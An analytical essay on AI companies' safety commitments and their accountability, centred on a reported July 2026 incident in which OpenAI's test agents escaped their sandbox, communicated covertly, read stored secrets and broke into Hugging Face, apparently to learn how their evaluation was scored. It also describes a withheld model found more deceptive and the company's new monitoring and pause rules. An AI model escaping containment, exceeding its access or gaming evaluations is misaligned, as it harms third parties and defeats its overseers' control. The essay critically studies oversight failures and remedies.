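A zero in this study can mean that a company broke its promise or that it published nothing about it. Most of the commitments didn't require publication, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures private. Some high marks also mean little. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-made audio and images, but half of them didn't make any and mostly passed automatically. Wang and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the commitments changed the companies' behaviour or the companies were already doing these things.

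The Seoul commitments of May 2024 had a clearer test. Sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish policies for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve published policies in 2025. The Midas Project also assessed the content of the policies and found that most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise by the February 2025 deadline (Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025)). Neither tally shows whether a company follows its policy. A lab could also publish a strict policy by the deadline, weaken it a year later, and still be counted as having kept its promise.

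The broadest score comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and the scale of American school grades. Four labs appear in both the Index and the White House study:

| Lab | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Index overall, July 2026 | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
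|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | C | D+ |
| Google | 77% | C | C- | D |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | D+ | F |

No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers the danger that AI escapes human control. Letter grades depend on the reviewers' standards, so a C from this panel could be a B from a more lenient one. The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades, but it still combines very different things. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

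The Index placed OpenAI first in risk assessment for its broader range of tests and its work with outside testers. That same month, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked another company. The grade may have been fair as a comparison of testing programmes, since a lab can run many good tests in an insecure setting. But a customer who took it as a measure of how well OpenAI contained its models would have been badly misled.

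### OpenAI's compute pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling AI much smarter than humans. It set up a team called Superalignment and gave itself four years. Less than a year later, the team's two leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded it. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never came close to receiving 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker more recently reported that the team got 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

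OpenAI later described the pledge as covering AI safety work in general, not just this team. According to a Fortune source cited by Quartz, the company also never made clear whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year.

The two readings of the pledge differ greatly because labs add computing power so quickly. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023 and tripled that within a year, a growth rate invented for illustration. If the pledge meant 20% of everything the company owned, it would have required 60 units for safety research after the first year. If it meant 5% a year of the original amount, it would have required 5 units, or 1.7% of the new total. On the second reading, even the New Yorker's figures might be consistent with the pledge.

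Most people who read the announcement surely expected more than that. A company trying to honour its promise would also have been unlikely to refuse the requests. On the available evidence, OpenAI broke the pledge as its own researchers understood it, but outsiders would need a yearly figure for all its safety computing to tell whether it broke the pledge on the most lenient reading.

The pledge also exposes a weakness in the White House scores. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports for fairness, and gave OpenAI the point for advancing AI safety research. A company's publications can show that it does some safety research, but rarely how much it refused to fund.

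### Google's late Gemini report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke the commitments the company had made to the White House and at the Seoul summit. Google said the release was experimental, but *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, points out that anyone could use the model for free.

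Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after the model's launch. Fortune reports that Google called the claim that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager". In the introduction to the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised to publish regular reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". By 9 May it had replaced that sentence with a note that it might update model cards from time to time.

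Google published a longer report in late June. Fortune (2025) reports that in August a group of British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust, and Google answered that its models go through rigorous checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute. The answer didn't mention that, as Google had also said, the institute got the model only after its public release, when testing could still find dangers but couldn't inform the decision to release it.

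Google's practice then improved. It published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro at launch in November 2025 and a separate report on dangerous capabilities the same month. The Future of Life Institute gave the company a B- for information sharing in July 2026, the same grade as OpenAI. One timely publication is fairly weak evidence of reform, because Google had good reason to be careful after months of criticism. The better test is whether it publishes as promptly for a minor model that journalists ignore, or when a rival is about to launch. Dataconomy (2025) noted that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, without a report in April 2025.

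In the White House study, Google scored 86% on public reporting for its conduct up to the end of 2024. Less than three months later, it released its most capable model without any report. The score described Google's past conduct accurately enough but did not reliably predict what it would do next.

### Measures an outsider can follow

An outsider can learn more from a few simple measures, calculated in the same way for several years, than from a single overall grade. These four use dates and counts that often become public:

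| Measure | How to calculate it | How a lab could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Days from discovery to disclosure | Count from the day any employee first noticed the problem to the day the lab told the public | Date the discovery from the end of its own inquiry |
| Share of incidents that others found first | Divide the incidents that victims, journalists or researchers found before the lab did by all known incidents of similar severity | Publish many trivial incidents |
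| Share of deadlines kept | Divide the dated promises that the lab met on time by all those that fell due | Set easy deadlines, or move them |
| Releases delayed on safety grounds | Record the length of each delay, the reason and who ordered it | Present an ordinary delay as a safety measure |

The first measure should make some allowance for security. A lab may have to fix a weakness before describing it publicly, so an outsider should also record when the lab told the people at risk. They can usually act on a private warning, which the lab has much less excuse to delay.

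Unlike a simple count, the second measure doesn't penalise labs for being honest. Suppose two labs each have 20 serious incidents, and outsiders discover four at each. The honest lab publishes the other 16, so others found 20% of its known incidents first. The secretive lab publishes none, so its figure is 100%, although it has only four known incidents. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May 2026, and the incident counts against the company by this measure because Reuters revealed it before OpenAI did, as Mission Local recounts.

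Deadlines are useful evidence of reform because there are so many of them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reformed lab meets 95% of its deadlines, an unreformed one meets 75%, and an outsider is initially 30% confident that a lab has reformed. A reformed lab would have about a 60% chance of meeting ten deadlines in a row, and an unreformed one about 6%, so seeing the lab meet all ten would raise the outsider's confidence to 82%. But one efficient document team might meet all ten at a lab whose leaders still ignored warnings. An outsider should therefore give most weight to deadlines that the lab had to sacrifice something to meet, such as finishing a safety test before a major launch.

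Delays are the hardest of the four to interpret. A lab with no delays may be reckless, or it may have fixed its problems early. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it had paused AI training for two weeks, according to Fortune. An outsider would want to know which training runs stopped and whether the company had planned to run them during those weeks. A delay is better evidence if the lab's safety staff ordered it, the lab gave a specific reason, and another lab released a competing model in the meantime.

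California's first summary of incident reports, due in 2027, will not name companies, but outsiders can compare its total with the incidents labs have disclosed themselves. If the state's total is higher, some labs have kept serious incidents from the public. A total of zero would reveal much less, because the law's definition did not cover even the attack on Hugging Face.

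## OpenAI after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI has since paused some of its training, published a technical report, let in outside investigators and withheld a model it had planned to release. California is suing the company. Less than five months have passed, so outsiders don't yet have a long record of conduct and must judge OpenAI mainly by its remedies.

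Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that nearly everything known about the attack comes from four sources: OpenAI's report, its talk at a security conference, a Hugging Face blog post and the outside investigation.

### What staff and leaders knew

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. The model most responsible for the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

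| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Let the work continue |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage and another alert, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal system | Took the system offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and added safeguards |
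| 7 July | | Resumed the evaluations |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an unknown attacker had broken in | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack | Stopped the evaluation, told Hugging Face, and told the public on 21 July |
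| 23–29 July | | Shut down work on the model family on 23 July, stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July, and shut down one more version on 29 July |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the tool that had raised the June alert.

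OpenAI's handling of the warnings got worse as they became clearer. The May warning was already specific, since the team saw the kind of internet access that an isolated test environment exists to prevent. It does not seem to have reached anyone who would stop the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, concludes that the team decided not to halt the work or tell its superiors. That is plausible, but OpenAI's report describes only what the team saw, so the team may have told a manager who did nothing.

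In June the warning did reach people who could act on it. They correctly traced the activity to the evaluation but advised against stopping it. As Mowshowitz complains, the report contains almost nothing about what employees were thinking. They may have assumed that strange behaviour was normal in a hacking test, in which case they needed better training. If they were reluctant to interrupt an expensive run, the company needed to change what it rewarded.

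The problem appears to have reached the leaders responsible for incident response by 5 July. OpenAI writes that the existence of the message board and the importance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to them, although the company's responders had identified the board eight days earlier. If OpenAI's account is accurate, these leaders didn't knowingly ignore the danger, but they ran a system in which the people who had seen it failed to make them understand it.

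The decision to resume on 7 July is the hardest to defend. OpenAI restarted the evaluations two days after finding a serious compromise of its own systems, without understanding how the agents were working together. It took precautions first, and a failed precaution doesn't prove negligence. Whether the precautions were reasonable depends on what the person who approved the restart had been told, and the report's timeline doesn't identify that person.

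The New York Times has also reported that OpenAI ignored warnings from its own staff. If those warnings described this danger and senior managers read them, ignoring them would be more damaging than mishandling an alert. Outsiders would need to see the messages, with dates and recipients, to confirm this.

OpenAI can say that it told the public within a day or so of connecting its agents to the attack, but this was 56 days after staff first saw forbidden internet access on 26 May. The shorter delay is a fair measure of how quickly OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, while the longer one shows how long it had known that its containment was failing.

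### What California alleges

The attack was a governance breach as well as a security incident only if OpenAI's leaders were at fault. In the lawsuit filed on 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that they were. The complaint accuses OpenAI of failing "to comply with its own internal policies", continuing tests despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak, and misleading the public with assurances about robust monitoring and secure test environments. According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

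No court has ruled on these allegations. The claim about monitoring has some support from OpenAI, which wrote in August that its monitoring had concentrated on internal use of its best models and on its most advanced training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The case could depend on exactly what OpenAI had told the public, because a statement that it monitored all its experiments would have been false, while a vaguer assurance that it monitored its models may have been only incomplete.

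The claim about internal policies is harder to assess from outside. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its frontier safety policy, requires safeguards during development, not just before release, once a model reaches a "Critical" level of danger. In August OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it says took no part in the attack, might have reached that level for hacking. If California could show that the research prototype had also reached that level before July, and that OpenAI's leaders knew, it would have a clear breach of a written rule. California might also find that OpenAI broke an unpublished rule, such as one on how to respond to security alerts.

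*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified. Other labs may well have had similar trouble, and a state that wants safer testing everywhere should look at them too. But if every lab already knew of the problem, it is harder to argue that OpenAI couldn't have foreseen it. The reply also doesn't address what OpenAI's staff did with their own alerts.

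### Pauses and a withheld model

OpenAI described its first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested on a smaller scale. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety.

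The attack was only part of the reason for the pause. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the attack had made them more urgent. According to Fortune, OpenAI had already committed in its Preparedness Framework to pausing if a model reached the Critical level, as Astra seemed to have done. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI had also told the White House it would delay Astra's release.

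OpenAI kept an old promise when doing so required a sacrifice, which is good evidence about how it treats its promises. The pause depended on OpenAI's own finding, and the company could have decided that the evidence about Astra was too uncertain. Anthropic had faced a similar prospect six months earlier and dropped its general duty to pause before it applied. OpenAI's decision is still weaker evidence than it would have been in a quiet year, because it came less than three weeks after the company had found the last running version of the model behind the attack.

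In late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models again. A spokesperson said training would resume only when the company was confident in additional safeguards, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. Unlike the first pause, this one had no announced end date, but OpenAI alone would decide when to resume.

At about the same time, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

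Shelving a launch costs money and helps rivals, so a company indifferent to safety would have been tempted to relax the standard. However, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it seems to have lost weeks of sales rather than a generation of models. Withholding a model is also weaker evidence of reform when a regulator is watching, because an unreformed lab might do the same. Investigators were already examining one escape, and another incident caused by a model that had failed OpenAI's own tests could have been ruinous in court.

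### What OpenAI disclosed and repaired

On 24 July, after executives at other AI companies demanded details, OpenAI promised to publish a technical report once its review was complete. It gave no date (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published the report 33 days later, a reasonable time for such a complicated attack.

Some of what OpenAI disclosed was already coming out. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI claimed responsibility. By 20 July, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI therefore had little chance of keeping its role secret, so even an unreformed lab would probably have admitted responsibility.

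Hugging Face could not have known about the May sighting or the June decision, and both are embarrassing for OpenAI. The company could have left them out of its report and hoped that no investigator would find them, although California was already investigating. It also admitted that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". A court can use these specific facts against OpenAI, so the report is better evidence of reform than an apology would have been. The account is still incomplete, because OpenAI presented it as a record of technical lessons and said it was separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

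Repairing the harm to Hugging Face has received less attention. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reports that the company asked OpenAI for full records of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power. By 27 July OpenAI had agreed to neither. The $100 million was an opening demand and may have far exceeded the harm, but the records would have helped Hugging Face check what the agents had taken.

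OpenAI has also sent notices to more than 100 third parties. People whose systems an agent may have entered need these notices to protect themselves, and they can check them against their own records. Some notices came late. According to *Media Monitor*, the Australian government said OpenAI took 84 days to tell it about a breach of the national healthcare system. That count starts from the breach, and OpenAI may not have known about it for part of that time, in which case slow detection would be part of the failure.

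### The investigation by METR and Redwood

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

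The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The original plan was for two days at the end of July, but the company invited them back twice in August after they raised questions and noted gaps in the data. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. There was too much material to read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

OpenAI let the outside investigators examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May warning and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The company's internal investigation and its planned remedies were also out of scope. The outside investigation is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but it can't show whether managers acted properly or whether the new safeguards work.

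As usual, METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and METR could describe the terms and say whether anything important was missing. METR said that, apart from the cases noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

Wijk and colleagues say they worried that the investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They admit that this worry affected some of their drafting and editing choices, but they stand by their conclusions. They also praised OpenAI's openness and thought the investigation set an excellent precedent. It is a useful precedent for letting outsiders in early, but it falls short as a model for judging remediation. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation should also ask whether the developer's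 planned countermeasures would fix the root causes, which could take weeks or months.

### Whether the new rules would have stopped the attack

OpenAI announced its main monitoring rules on 18 August. Automated systems must now monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which OpenAI's stronger models use tools. If these systems detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

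OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but missing alerts were only part of the problem. A tool had alerted staff two weeks before the intrusion, and they let the evaluation continue. The rule about pausing is therefore the more valuable change. Responders had established on 27 June that the activity was real, so under the new rule they would have been expected to stop it.

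OpenAI's worst decision was to resume testing on 7 July, but the 30-minute rule does not govern when work may restart. In its technical report, OpenAI promised a protocol that would specify who can pause work, notify those affected and approve a restart. Outsiders should want to see that protocol more than anything else OpenAI has promised to produce, because it would show whether the people who want the results can still approve a restart.

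By November OpenAI had gone further. Its safety news page, OpenAI's *Safety*, announces Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. The tool appeared on 9 November, about eleven weeks after OpenAI had promised something similar in the technical report. On 18 November it published OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses involving tools, after finding that isolated environments alone could not contain its most capable models.

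The November safeguards include an automatic stop if a model in training reaches the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. An automatic stop is better than relying on staff to pause a run, because an on-call engineer may be unwilling to interrupt an important one.

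OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says structured safety documentation "should be required" before the company continues any of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI has not yet made this a rule. It was still working on the framework and described full safety cases as an aspiration. Outsiders should give OpenAI little credit for this until it commits to stopping a run that lacks the documents.

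### The remedies under the five tests

The table applies the five tests for a costly act to the main remedies and classes each as a signal, a constraint or neither.

| Remedy | Who can undo it? | Who would enforce it? | How soon did it bind? | What does it cost OpenAI? | Would outsiders know if OpenAI broke or reversed it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pauses (announced August and September) | OpenAI | Nobody outside | At once | Lost research time | Only through staff or assessors | Moderate signal |
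| Monitoring and 30-minute rule (18 August) | OpenAI | Its own managers | In stages | About a fifth more computing for the work it monitors | Only through staff or assessors | Constraint on staff, but not on leaders |
| Technical report (26 August) | Nobody, now that it is public | Courts and regulators, if it is misleading | On publication | Embarrassment, and evidence for opponents | In part, because METR and Hugging Face have some of the records | Moderate signal |
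| METR and Redwood investigation (29 July to 26 August) | Nobody, though OpenAI need not repeat it | METR, by publishing | At once | Staff time and exposure of private records | Yes, within the agreed scope | Weak to moderate signal |
| Notices to over 100 third parties (after the July disclosure) | Nobody | Recipients with legal claims | On receipt | Possible claims for damage | Yes, if recipients check their own records | Neither |
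| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld (reported 28 September) | OpenAI | Its own managers | At once | Delayed sales | Yes, because a release is public | Moderate signal |
| *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) | OpenAI | Its own managers | At once for safeguards already running | Slower research | Only through staff or assessors | Constraint on staff, but not on leaders |

The notices count as neither, because OpenAI had strong legal and practical reasons to send them whether or not it had reformed. They still help the people affected more than a pause in training does.

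The monitoring rules and the November safeguards matter most for safety. They could stop an engineer from letting a suspicious run continue, even if the engineer has learned nothing from the July attack. But the leaders who adopted them can also relax them, perhaps when a rival is about to launch a better model. They have a real incentive to do so because monitoring takes a lot of compute. If a workload needs 1,000 chips, OpenAI's estimate implies that monitoring it takes about 200 more.

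OpenAI could make these rules bind its leaders with little extra effort by writing them into the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow, where it could not relax them in secret. The nonprofit's safety committee could also require OpenAI to get its consent before loosening them. The embedded assessors OpenAI announced in November might be able to tell outsiders whether staff follow the rules, if their terms allow them to check.

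### Signs that little has changed

Nguyen and colleagues write that third-party researchers or affected companies have disclosed at least a dozen more cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI. A lab that has decided to be open should normally disclose such incidents before outsiders do, because it has the logs.

California's complaint suggests a larger gap. OpenAI has admitted more than 80 losses of control, but the complaint counts only 27 incidents made public, so the public knows about a third of them at most. The 80 may include trivial cases, such as an agent harmlessly opening a forbidden web page. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) notes that the Guardian's account of the lawsuit does not explain what the 80 incidents were. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing a short description of each, with technical details removed.

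OpenAI's response to investigators is more worrying if California's account is right. The state alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Companies often resist subpoenas on their lawyers' advice, whether or not they have reformed. But the attorney general could read sensitive records without publishing them, so confidentiality is a weaker excuse here. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn may also have made other staff less willing to help investigators.

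Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that the known escapes were accidents from a single cluster of activity in May and June, involving the same few models and flawed testing procedures that OpenAI has since dropped. If so, outsiders should not count each newly revealed incident as a recurrence. An attack in June that becomes public in October cannot show whether OpenAI's new safeguards work, though the delay is some evidence of how open the company was in the meantime.

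At least one incident doesn't fit that defence. In late September OpenAI reported that agents had again broken out and reached the public internet, the first case since it took preventive measures. The containment failure had recurred within about two months of the attack. OpenAI's response looks better than it did in May, because it published an account and had just paused training. Chen added that OpenAI now monitors all training runs and has moved between 5% and 10% of its computing power away from training. That is a substantial sacrifice if outsiders can confirm it, but OpenAI's history with its 2023 computing pledge is a reason to ask for the figures.

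### The argument over "rogue" agents

Nguyen and colleagues argue that when people call the agents "rogue" or "misaligned", as many do, they hide the decisions of those who set the agents' goals and limits. They trace 64 days of such decisions, from the first warning on 26 May to the last shutdown on 29 July, and warn that investigators who start from the model's behaviour may end up building OpenAI's defence for it.

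OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the attack mainly as a security issue and later understood that the models had used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The technical report attributes the behaviour to a rare combination of events, including tasks that were impossible to complete.

Both explanations can be true. According to Constantin, OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. That helps explain the models' behavior, but people at OpenAI designed the training and decided how closely to check it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, OpenAI needs to change how it trains its models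 as well as where it runs them.

Nguyen and colleagues go too far in claiming there is no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable. The September escape is some evidence that control is difficult, although poor safeguards could also explain it. But they are right about responsibility. Even if nobody could have predicted exactly what the agents would do, staff had seen forbidden internet access in May, and someone approved the restart on 7 July. If a lab can't reliably control a model, it has even more reason to stop when an alert turns out to be real.

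### A provisional judgment

OpenAI's managers probably failed in their duty to act on warnings, though it isn't yet clear how senior those managers were or which written rule they broke. Since then the company has made real changes to how it tests its models, and some of those changes address the decisions that went wrong. There is much less evidence that it has become more open with people who could hold it to account.

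The dispute over the subpoenas could decide whether an outsider should think OpenAI has probably reformed, as a rough calculation with invented percentages shows. Suppose the outsider starts with 30% confidence that it has. The pauses and the withheld model probably came from the same change of policy, so they should count as one piece of evidence. If 60% of reformed labs and 20% of unreformed ones would have done as much under this pressure, confidence rises to 56%. Now suppose that 40% of reformed labs and 80% of unreformed ones would give an attorney general as little as California alleges OpenAI has given. If the allegation is true, confidence falls to 39%.

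OpenAI could justify more confidence by giving California the full list of incidents, publishing the rules for restarting a suspended test, and identifying the level of manager who approved the restart on 7 July. It would be even better if an assessor staged a false escape without warning the on-call team and staff stopped the work within 30 minutes. If OpenAI tells those affected by the next real incident within days, before any victim or journalist reports it, that will be a clear break with its conduct between May and July.

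Other findings would count heavily against the company. Court documents might show that senior leaders read the staff warnings and chose to continue, which would mean that an apparent failure of communication was actually an integrity violation. A second escape under the November safeguards would suggest they were poorly designed, but it would be far worse if OpenAI knew about the escape and kept it quiet. Outsiders should also watch whether OpenAI keeps the 30-minute rule the first time that following it might delay a major launch.
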